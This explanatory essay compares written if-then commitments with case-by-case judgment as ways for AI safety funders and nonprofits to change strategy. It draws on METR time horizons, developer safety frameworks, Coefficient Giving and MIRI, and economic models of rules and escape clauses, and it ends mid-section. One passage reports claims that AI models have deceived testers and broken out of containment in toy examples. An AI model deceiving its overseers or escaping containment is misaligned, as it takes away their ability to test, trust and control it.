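# Written If-Then Plans or Ongoing Judgment: How AI Safety Organizations Decide When to Change Strategy

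## What a written if-then plan contains

AI safety organizations are the nonprofits and grantmakers that try to lower the risk of serious harm from advanced AI. They pay for technical research, train researchers, advise governments and campaign for laws. How they divide their money depends a good deal on their timelines, meaning their estimates of when AI will reach some stated level, such as doing most intellectual work. A funder that expects twenty more years can pay for doctoral students and for basic research that may take many years to produce results, while one that expects three has reason to prefer work that can matter within that time, which often means policy.

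New evidence about timelines keeps arriving, and some of it conflicts. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reported on eleven weeks of work inside the AI developer Anthropic. According to a news report, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had moved many people towards shorter timelines. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same month, used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models handle far shorter tasks in real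 work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. A funder with a strategy suited to long timelines could read all three and reasonably be unsure whether to change it.

An if-then plan is a written commitment to make a named change in spending, staffing or advocacy when a named observation arrives. The alternative is judgment, also called discretion, which means deciding case by case with no rule fixed in advance. People who favour plans worry that an organization relying on judgment will explain away awkward evidence or react months late, while those who favour judgment worry that a rule written today will fit badly with the circumstances when it is applied.

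Most proposals fall somewhere in between. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, shifted its focus to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work) because it expected AGI soon. A forum commenter, untanglerfish, suggested that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to returning to its broader work if AI investment fell below some number of billions a year or models missed some benchmark by 2030. The commenter left both numbers as X. This commitment would cover only the decision to return and leave the organization's other decisions to judgment.

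### An idea from AI developers

The if-then form comes from the debate over how companies should handle dangerous models. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on the major AI companies to make "if-then" commitments, stating the specific safety measures they would take if they found specific red-line capabilities in their systems. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea at length in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In his commitments, if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay release or further development until it does. He calls capability X a tripwire. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give him a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a biological one. A company that finds this ability may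 release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it.

Karnofsky saw a political advantage in this, because people who think such a model is imminent and people who think it is decades away can sign the same commitment. The sceptics expect to pay for little beyond the testing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, made the same case for legislation during the dispute over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. A company can also work back from the tripwire to plan for the security staff it will need. But for risks that build up through many small incidents, Karnofsky thought that noticing and reacting might work better than precommitment.

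Sixteen developers promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and they describe if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks. The response to a trigger varies widely. Meta stops development at its "critical" level, while NVIDIA's highest risk score leads to a detailed assessment that an independent committee must approve. In 2025, several developers reported that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out a dangerous capability, and they added safeguards as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues found that outside checks of compliance remain limited, so it is hard to tell how faithfully companies follow their frameworks.

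Karnofsky wrote for companies and governments. He mentioned in passing that civil society institutions might publish commitments too, but did not work out what such a commitment would look like for an organization that builds no AI.

### The parts of a plan

The following clause is invented, purely as an illustration of what a funder might write:

> If METR publishes a 50% time horizon above 24 hours for any model, we move 20% of next year's budget from long-run research to policy within 60 days.

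METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model runs.

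A complete plan has seven parts. The invented clause has four of them.

| Part | What it settles | In the invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the organization watches | A time horizon that METR publishes |
| Threshold | The value that counts | Above 24 hours, at 50% success, for any model |
| Action | The change that follows | 20% of next year's budget goes from long-run research to policy |
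| Deadline | How soon the change must happen | 60 days |
| Adjudicator | Who rules on whether the trigger has fired | Missing |
| Escape clause | When, and at what cost, the organization may depart from the plan | Missing |
| Review date | When the organization must renew or rewrite the plan | Missing |

The observation and its threshold together make up the trigger. The word "publishes" matters in this clause because a model's time horizon could pass 24 hours without a published figure, and the plan would then not require the funder to act. METR warns readers not to treat its figures as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

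The measure itself also changes. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks far longer than the old ones. A careful drafter would therefore name the version of the measure, or state that the latest version always applies.

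The observation a plan relies on may also fail to track what the organization cares about. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, writes that each tripwire should connect to a plausible account of how harm would come about and be specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. If the funder's concern is AI that takes over AI research, a time horizon in software is an indirect measure. One task in METR's November update required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. A funder could base a trigger on performance in that task, and it might fire at a very different time from the 24-hour trigger.

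A threshold stated as a number is much harder to dispute than one stated in words. Karnofsky points out that developers' early frameworks used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave a lot of room for interpretation once models get close. Choosing the number is difficult, though. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, with a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, models would reach the invented threshold of 24 hours in about 26 months, or in about 15 months with the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so for a while the threshold was outside the range that METR could measure well.

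A trigger based on a multiple, such as "when the time horizon has grown tenfold", is no safer than one based on an absolute figure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much easier step than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold, so the same trigger would represent different amounts of progress depending on the starting point.

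The plan needs to define the action too. A grant to a university group that drafts testing standards could count as research or as policy, so a director who dislikes the clause could satisfy it by relabelling the grant. Some of next year's budget may already be committed to grantees under signed agreements. Karnofsky argues that developers don't need an elaborate commitment where a cheap, quick measure would deal with a risk, because they can take the measure when the risk looks plausible. By the same reasoning, a nonprofit gains most from planning changes it cannot improvise, such as hiring a policy team or winding down a research programme. The deadline also matters, because if time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 40% during the 60 days the clause allows.

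The three missing parts would take only a few more sentences. The funder could name its board, or an outside panel, as adjudicator. An escape clause could let the board set the rule aside by a two-thirds vote, provided that it publishes its reasons within a month. Without an escape clause, an organization facing a case its drafters didn't foresee has to either follow a rule that makes no sense in that case or break its word. Karnofsky warned in his Carnegie primer that many of the tests and protections in use in 2024 might look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, which suggests setting a review date about a year out for a clause that rests on one AI benchmark.

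### Forecasts and runbooks

An if-then plan differs from a forecast because it includes a decision about what to do if a threshold is reached. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, interprets METR's January data as growth of about ten times a year, expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, and says the current rate suggests a median of three years to AGI. A funder could accept all of this without having decided anything about its budget. Forecasts help in choosing a threshold that is neither about to be reached nor too far off, but two people with quite different forecasts can agree on the plan.

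A runbook is a list of tasks prepared for a crisis. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, lists nine topics that an organization's policy for AI incidents should cover, including who takes part in the response, who makes the decisions, how to handle communications and who will revise the procedures. Settling these beforehand saves time once somebody has decided to act, but it does not oblige anybody to act. The invented clause, by contrast, leaves the funder no choice about the 20% once the trigger condition is met.

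### How tightly a plan binds

The same clause can bind an organization firmly or hardly at all, depending on where it is recorded. A private note in the director's files binds least. Whoever wrote it can drop it without consequence, though it still records what they thought before the evidence came in. A board resolution is harder to escape, because staff who want to depart from it must ask the board for another vote. If the organization publishes the clause as its intention, donors, grantees and critics can compare its conduct with the text.

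An organization can still rewrite its plan after publishing it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's account of the changes to Anthropic's safety policy, notes that the company could always revise its commitments, although outsiders easily got the impression that it was binding itself "to the mast". The most binding arrangement gives money to a third party, which pays it out only when the plan's trigger is met. The organization then can't get the money back if it changes its mind.

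A plan counts as a precommitment when it is hard to abandon because others can see it, enforce it or control the money. A private note is therefore not a precommitment, and a board resolution is one only if the board would really hold the staff to it. Being precise does not make a plan binding, since a funder can keep an exact rule private or publish a vague one. The commenter who wrote to 80,000 Hours asked for plans that are both specific and public. The two requests belong together because nobody can tell whether an organization has broken a promise that has no threshold.

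### What a nonprofit can bind

Unlike a developer, which can hold back a model, a nonprofit can withhold only money, staff and public positions, and this affects almost every part of its plan.

A developer can make the observations in its plan by testing its own models, but a nonprofit usually waits for someone else to measure and publish, and may not see the most important results. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed from METR's November report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. The planned actions also differ. A developer's triggers lead to stronger protections as models improve. A nonprofit needs clauses for both faster and slower progress, because it could stay with slow research as AI speeds up or stay in emergency mode after progress stalls. The commenter's proposal to 80,000 Hours covers the stall, and the invented clause covers the speed-up.

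Karnofsky suggests an escape clause that releases a developer from its commitments if a less careful rival is close to building more capable models. This makes little sense for a funder, which doesn't lose market share by moving a grant. A funder's escape clause has to cover other problems, such as a faulty measurement or a lack of policy groups worth funding.

Enforcement is also weaker for a nonprofit, which has only its board and donors to hold it to a plan. Transformer describes three positions on who should enforce developers' commitments: the companies themselves, governments that make companies write and keep their own commitments, or governments that write the commitments. A large donor could perhaps copy the second position by requiring each grantee to write a plan and stick to it, while letting the grantee choose the triggers.

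Keeping the promise also has a less direct benefit for a funder than for a developer. A developer that keeps its commitment withholds a dangerous model from the public until protections are in place. When a funder follows the 24-hour clause, it moves a fifth of a budget, and any effect on risk depends on what the policy groups achieve with the money.

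## How safety funders and nonprofits have changed course by judgment

Two well-known AI safety organizations have changed strategy substantially in recent years and explained the changes publicly afterwards, without citing any trigger they had written down beforehand. Coefficient Giving, a funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, doubled its AI safety giving in 2025 and expects nearly to triple it in 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, gave up its main research programme and set out to persuade governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

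### Coefficient Giving's growth

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organizations into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

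The post's author, who leads this grantmaking, wrote that many experts now expected transformative AI sooner than they had before, perhaps within a few years. The author's own timelines had also shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI coding agents, unprecedented revenue growth at the leading AI companies, and daily use of AI. The author remained uncertain and thought most of the work was worth doing even if timelines turned out to be long.

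Alexander Berger, the chief executive, had described the evidence in more detail in March, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. METR's time horizons seemed to be growing faster, and an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI showed no sign of slowing. AI systems were doing large pieces of engineering work, such as building a compiler. Berger had spent most of his time at the organization on global health, and at the start of each of the last few years he had half expected AI progress to slow. It never did, and he came to see fast progress as the default. He qualified this view in footnotes, noting that timelines sometimes seem to lengthen in summer and shorten in winter, and that extrapolating from recent growth can drive bubbles.

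Some of these observations are numbers, so Coefficient Giving could have used them as triggers. But neither Berger nor the September post gave a value that the evidence had crossed. The closest thing to an if-then plan in either document is a goal from early 2025 to prepare to respond faster "if we do find ourselves in short timelines worlds". The goal didn't include a threshold or say who would judge whether it had been met.

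It did lead to a new team, now run by Claire Zabel, a long-serving member of staff. Her team plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the other AI teams hedge across timelines. Coefficient Giving's November 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, describes the group's task as finding and launching projects that would be especially useful if AI arrives before most of the people who matter understand how fast it is moving. This is closer to a runbook than to an if-then plan, because the team prepares responses without specifying what would trigger them.

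Shorter timelines were only one reason Coefficient Giving increased its spending. It also expects a wave of new donors and wants organizations to be ready for their money. Because hiring and planning take time, it considers a grant today worth more than the same grant in two years. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith he had basically no idea how large Coefficient Giving would become as a result. The expected donors would be a reason to grow even if nobody's timelines had changed, and the funder is also greatly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare this year.

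The organization also approves grants faster than it used to. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. When the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wanted to found an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. By comparison, the invented 24-hour clause gave a funder 60 days to move a fifth of its budget, though that is a bigger job than approving one grant.

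Judgment also let Coefficient Giving depart quickly from its own expectations. In a March letter, it warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating new organizations that could absorb more money in later years. By September, it was on course to give nearly three times as much as in 2025. A budget rule written in March might have limited the increase. But a grantee or donor who planned around the letter would have expected a much smaller increase, and Coefficient Giving did not explain in its September post what had changed.

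### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI was founded to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. In 2013 it began to concentrate on theoretical research into how idealized agents reason, and in 2017 it shifted its focus to a new programme that involved much more engineering.

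That programme ended as MIRI's main effort in December 2020. MIRI (2024) quotes the announcement by Nate Soares, one of its leaders, who wrote that the push had "largely failed" in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Soares based this judgment on their confidence in the research and, in the quoted passage, mentioned no missed milestone.

MIRI had nothing ready to replace the programme, and it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting its older research on a smaller scale and writing up its views. In 2023 it moved to policy and public communication, and in January 2024 it announced that these would probably take priority over research. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can secure them. If governments would not go that far, MIRI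 wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

MIRI gave its reasons after making the change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public and policymakers had also been more receptive to arguments about extinction than MIRI had predicted. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s site for a week, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader began by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI's chief executive, who attended, wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this much interest at the start of the year.

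A plan based on AI benchmarks would have included few of the reasons MIRI changed course. MIRI already had short timelines, and it changed mainly because it had lost hope in technical research and gained some hope in politics. It could perhaps have written a political trigger, such as a certain number of legislators publicly discussing extinction, but it says it did not expect this to happen so soon.

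In a footnote to the update, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI's staff dissented from the overall choice. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical work on safety standards would do more than public argument. A commenter objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, too few for their failures to show that the problem was out of reach. If MIRI had written down in 2017 what would count as failure, the two sides could have argued about whether the programme met that description, rather than about whose judgment of its prospects to trust.

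The change also carried a financial risk. At the end of 2024, MIRI had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and had not run a fundraiser since 2019. This reserve let it change direction without first winning over new donors. But it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also pay for communications and policy. A published plan might have let it find out earlier.

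### The case for judgment

Holden Karnofsky, whose Carnegie primer helped popularize if-then commitments, had earlier written a well-known defence of judgment in philanthropy. In an essay on "hits-based giving", which Open Philanthropy published in April 2016, he said he suspected that a small number of enormous successes account for much of the good philanthropy does. A $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths has the same expected value as one certain to prevent 500, so a funder may reasonably back projects that will probably fail. He cited the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farm research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill.

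Good grants are hard to specify in advance if the aim is successes like these. A rule that demands strong evidence or agreement among experts would exclude many neglected ideas, since an idea that has both has usually attracted other funders already. Karnofsky also worried that staff who think ahead to the public write-up might avoid a grant whose case is complex and rests on many scattered pieces of information. To try to prevent this, Open Philanthropy had staff recommend grants in internal documents and had other people write the public version once decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

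Karnofsky wanted few people to make each decision, because a compromise among many is likely to be defensible but not exceptional. In 2016, he and Tuna still both had to approve every grant. His long-term goal was for the best-informed person on each cause to decide most of its strategy and grants. Coefficient Giving now requires one additional approval, which is a step in that direction.

Coefficient Giving's early work on AI partly supports his argument. It began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 people in each cohort and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. It is hard to imagine a trigger that would have led a funder to back that project. However, Coefficient Giving chose these examples itself, and they give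 little indication of how many similar bets failed. *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, written by a sympathetic outsider, later proposed a study to find out, which would be a fairer test than a list of successes.

Karnofsky was also writing about how to choose grants, not when to change strategy. The 24-hour clause, for instance, lets staff choose which policy groups receive the money. Good grants are hard to describe, which is a strong argument against a plan that names grantees years ahead but a much weaker one against a plan that only moves money between broad areas.

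A better argument for judgment is that evidence can build up gradually. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford's philanthropy centre, PACS, Tuna said that no single argument had persuaded her that AI was urgent. She had watched the evidence build up and trusted the colleagues closest to it. A plan with one threshold handles such evidence badly, because many moderate surprises can together justify a change even if none of them crosses the threshold. Measures can also become less useful, as METR's time horizon did when models began to exhaust its tasks. A funder using judgment could look at company revenues instead, while one bound to the 24-hour threshold would have had to rewrite that clause of its plan.

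Delegation lets a funder approve grants quickly, but its leaders can still be slow to see that a strategy needs to change. Tuna's organization identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but acted on it slowly, partly because it had decided to wait for more data, and she regretted the delay. A written deadline might have forced an earlier decision, but a plan that required the missing data before any spending would have produced the same delay.

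### The complaint about scoring rubrics

In 2025, the head of an advocacy group that several safety funders had turned down complained that the major funders judged most AI governance applications informally, without a scoring rubric. A rubric lists the criteria for a grant and the points available for each. He had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Without a rubric, he argued, applicants cannot tell what to aim for, and grantmakers drift towards work that feels familiar. He thought this drift helped to explain why they supported far more researchers than advocates. When Open Philanthropy rejected his group, it expressed doubts about the group's political skill and gave no score or benchmark.

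He had an obvious stake in the matter, and a rejection letter shows only what a funder chose to tell an applicant. Open Philanthropy did publish criteria for AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness, but it assessed them "holistically", without assigning points. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, managers score each application between −5 and +5, and the fund supports those whose average score clears a cut-off. The managers have no common set of criteria for scoring.

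Several grantmakers answered the critic. One feared that if funders counted meetings with congressional staff, advocacy groups would arrange pointless meetings. Another thought cost-effectiveness in AI safety was so hard to estimate that funders mostly had to make qualitative best guesses. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functioning fund had formal criteria, and said his own fund deliberately brought together people with different principles. Some foundations do publish rubrics, so his doubt was mistaken, though those foundations mostly pay for services whose results are easier to count.

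The worry about pointless meetings is a weaker objection to what he actually proposed. Grantmakers would score each application and could then overrule the score if they wrote down why. Like an escape clause, this would preserve much of the freedom Karnofsky wanted while leaving a record of how often staff overruled the scores.

A rubric ranks current applications, and a funder can revise its weights at any time, so it would not settle when the funder should change strategy. Numbers make a revision easier to see, though. Coefficient Giving uses a numerical funding bar in some of its work. It lowered that bar this year from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a forum post about its support for the charity evaluator GiveWell. In its September post on AI safety, Coefficient Giving mentioned grants "clearly above our bar"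 but did not give the bar a value.

### What outsiders can check

When an organization explains a change afterwards, outsiders can check whether the facts it cites are true. For example, the heads of three AI companies did sign the statement on extinction, and METR's figures are public. Outsiders can also compare what an organization says at different times, such as in Coefficient Giving's March letter and September post. They can't check private impressions, such as those a grantmaker forms from using AI every day.

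It is much harder to tell which reasons led to the decision. Shorter timelines and the prospect of new donors both gave Coefficient Giving grounds to spend more, and its budget would look the same whichever mattered more. Explanations written afterwards also tend to focus on the evidence that favoured the change. Berger mentions a possible lull in AI progress in mid-2025 only in passing, and readers cannot tell whether a longer lull would have changed the plans.

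Outsiders also can't tell from these documents what the organizations would do if the evidence changed. MIRI wrote that it should simply drop any belief or strategy that proves wrong, but its 2024 update lists no observation that would send it back to research. Karnofsky's 2016 essay set a higher standard of openness. He wanted readers to learn the main premises behind a decision and how they might come to agree or disagree with it confidently. The September post explains why Coefficient Giving is spending more, but not how far it would cut back if timelines lengthened.

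Coefficient Giving may have worked this out privately. One sample task in its 2025 job advertisement was a memo on how much of its work on catastrophic risks was a bet on short timelines, and what it could do to move in either direction. If it published such a memo, donors could later compare its spending with what it wrote before the evidence came in.

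## When a written rule does better than judgment

A standard that nobody has written down can loosen without anyone noticing. Someone may say in 2020 that a certain behaviour in an AI system would alarm him, then see many milder versions of it over the next few years. When the behaviour itself appears, it looks like one more small step. An organization that decides case by case runs this risk whenever it compares new evidence with last year's evidence rather than with what it originally said would matter.

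*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies should act as if they had signed a commitment that somebody might have written in 2020. The imagined commitment is to pause AI development if AI appears deceptive or misaligned, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or shows some degree of agency, meaning the ability to pursue a goal over many steps. According to the post, AI models have now done or nearly done all of these things, so companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on which protections are warranted and the companies have put them in place. The post argues that a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause, even if some people doubt that it really met one of the conditions.

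But anyone who writes such a list today already knows what happened. Someone writing in 2020 would have had to guess, and would probably have included some events that still haven't occurred. The wording would have caused problems too. Programs that played complex video games already existed in 2020, so a trigger requiring "some degree" of agency would arguably have fired the day the plan was signed.

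Companies would also probably have refused to sign the imagined rule. Sceptics could sign Karnofsky's if-then commitments without giving up much, but a promise to halt all development after a toy example could soon prove expensive. The rule describes what a worried person would have wanted in 2020, and a company can fairly say it never agreed to that.

People may change a standard because they have learned something rather than because they have grown careless. Somebody who feared deceptive AI in 2020 may have pictured a far more capable system than the models that later misled their testers, and could reasonably worry less now. A rule written afterwards can't show whether people learned or grew careless, but one written and dated in advance can help if its drafters also recorded their reasons. Suppose they wrote that deception would matter because safety tests would stop being informative.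 A later reader could then ask whether the tests are still informative, which is easier to settle than whether people in general have become complacent.

A funder can keep such a record with little effort. Berger repeatedly half expected a slowdown. If he had written down each January how much AI progress by December would lead Coefficient Giving to change its budget, he would now have several dated answers to compare with what happened. Organizations that kept no such notes can still search old memos and emails for what their staff said at the time, which is better evidence than what staff remember now.

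### Economists on rules and discretion

Economists have debated the same choice for decades, mostly about central banks. Milton Friedman favoured rules because policymakers don't know how large the effects of their actions will be or when they will arrive. Defenders of discretion replied, as the economist Stanley Fischer described in 1988, that a central bank can always adopt a desirable policy by discretion, so a rule only takes options away.

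Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that policymakers can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule, even when they agree on their aims and know exactly what their actions will do. This happens because other people act today on what they expect the policymakers to do later.

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If people knew that the government would never pay for dams, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are there, the sensible decision is to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Kydland and Prescott stress that this happens even though the government considers the whole future each time it decides, because by then the houses are already standing.

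A funder can face the same problem. Suppose it announces that it will wind down its long-run research grants if AI speeds up, but the research groups believe it would never close a lab. They have no reason to look for other donors. When AI does speed up, ending the grants would put people out of work mid-project, so a considerate funder renews them. If the groups had believed the plan, they would have found other donors, and the funder could have moved its money elsewhere.

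This argument for rules applies only where expectations matter. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, making a new choice in each period gives the best result if later policy doesn't affect what people do earlier, or if what they do earlier doesn't affect the outcome. The speed of AI progress doesn't depend on what a grantmaker promises to do about it. Their argument therefore gives a funder good reason to write rules for starting or closing large programmes, which grantees must prepare for, but little reason to write them for a grant nobody expects.

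Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied a problem closer to that of a funder that distrusts its own future judgment. A person wants to save but knows he will be tempted to spend when the time comes. He also expects to learn something by then, such as how badly he needs the money. When he plans, he values spending c and saving k at θU(c) + W(k), where θ measures how useful spending turns out to be. When he chooses, he acts on θU(c) + βW(k). A β below 1 means he gives savings too little weight, and a lower β means a stronger temptation.

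If an outsider could verify θ, the person could sign a contract that set the right amount to save in each case, and temptation would do no harm. But only he observes θ, so he has to trade commitment off against flexibility. Amador and colleagues found conditions under which the best solution is a minimum savings rule, which requires him to save at least a certain amount and lets him choose whether to save more. He should have less freedom when temptation is stronger relative to the variation in his needs.

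A funder's evidence includes both published figures, such as METR's, which a plan can name, and its grantmakers' private impressions, which no outsider can verify. A clause modelled on the savings rule would set a minimum and let the staff decide how much more to give. For example, it could require that at least 10% of the budget go to policy once the trigger condition is met.

### Escape clauses

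A rule can also keep its exact figure and allow exceptions. Several economists, including Susanne Lohmann, studied such escape clauses around 1990. In one of their designs, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can dismiss him if it accepts a penalty. The banker keeps inflation low in ordinary times but yields to the government in an extreme shock, because otherwise it would find removing him worth the penalty.

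The effect of that cost depends on who bears it. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld (1991) examined governments that promise a fixed exchange rate but have an escape clause that lets them change it in a crisis. He found that a cost borne by society as a whole won't make a biased policymaker use the clause only when he should. The penalty has to hurt the policymaker without hurting everyone else, and his example is a salary cut that goes back into the government's budget. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann later developed a theory of commitment based on audience costs, the penalties a decision-maker faces when the people watching see a broken promise. She argued that well-designed institutions can make a commitment both credible and flexible.

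Obstfeld also found that an escape clause can do harm even in years when nobody uses it. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages. Employment then suffers even if the government keeps its promise, and the result can be far worse than under a fixed rate with no escape clause. Grantees could have a similar effect on a funder. If they expect the board to set its plan aside, they will put off preparing for the change, and when the trigger fires, their lack of preparation will give the board a good reason to do so.

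Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, asked when an escape clause is worth having. In their model, a superior sets limits for a manager who knows more but always wants to spend too much. The superior can pay for an audit that reveals what the manager knows. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the manager spend freely up to a threshold and, if he needs much more, ask for an audit that decides the amount. The superior should never audit everything, however cheap the audits are. When audits cost more, a more complicated rule may do better, but only if the superior can promise to stand by decisions that turn out to be wasteful. Few nonprofit boards could promise that. For a superior who can't, the threshold with an escape clause is the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile.

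Many governments' budget rules include clauses that allow exceptions. Halac and Yared recount that until 2010, Germany could depart from its rule in case of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since then, it has been able to do so only in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control, and only with parliament's approval and a plan for paying back the excess. The newer wording leaves much less to argue about. In an earlier paper on fiscal rules, though, Halac and Yared observe that no constitution can prescribe a policy for every possible shock, so some discretion may be best.

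### A worked example

A small model with invented figures shows how these considerations trade off. In the model, the condition that triggers the plan has been met, and a funder must decide how many percentage points of its budget to move from research to policy. The ideal shift is x + u, where x is the part the plan's drafters foresaw and u is the part they could not foresee.

The ideal move is x + u. A funder that follows its rule moves x, so it misses by u. A funder that uses judgment can see u and adjust for it, but it also has a bias, b, so it moves x + u + b and misses by b. The loss is the square of the miss, so a 20-point miss is four times as bad as a 10-point miss.

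Suppose b is 20, and u is +10 or −10, with a 40% chance of each, or +50 or −50, with a 10% chance of each. Under the rule, the loss is 100 in the 80% of cases where the surprise is small and 2,500 in the other 20%, so the average loss is 80 + 500 = 580. Under judgment, the loss is always 20², or 400. Judgment has the lower average loss despite its considerable bias, because the rule is occasionally off by 50.

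The rule can also include an escape clause that returns the choice to the funder's judgment. Invoking it adds 500 to the loss, about as much harm as missing the ideal by 22 points, so the total loss is 400 + 500 = 900. Keeping to the rule gives a loss of u², so an impartial adjudicator invokes the clause only when u² is above 900, which requires a surprise of 50 points in either direction. The average loss is 80% of 100 plus 20% of 900, which is 260.

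The result changes if the funder itself decides when to invoke the clause. The funder sincerely believes that x + u + b is the right shift, so it believes the rule misses by u + b, which means a loss of (u + b)², while invoking the clause means a loss of only 500. It therefore invokes the clause whenever (u + b)² is above 500. When u is +10, (u + b)² is 30², or 900, and the funder invokes the clause. When u is −10, it is only 100, and the funder keeps to the rule. It is 4,900 when u is +50 and 900 when u is −50, so the funder invokes the clause in both cases.

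| Surprise (u) | Chance | Rule | Judgment | Clause, impartial adjudicator | Clause, funder decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 40% | 100 | 400 | 100 | 900 |
| −10 | 40% | 100 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| +50 | 10% | 2,500 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| −50 | 10% | 2,500 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Average loss | | 580 | 400 | 260 | 580 |

The funder invokes the clause in 60% of cases, compared with 20% for the impartial adjudicator. The extra cases are all small surprises that favor the option the funder already prefers. The average loss rises to 580, which happens to equal the loss under the plain rule.

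A bias towards moving too little money gives the same averages, because the surprises are symmetric. This matters for safety organizations because their critics accuse them of reacting late more often than of overreacting.

The ranking depends heavily on the size of the bias:

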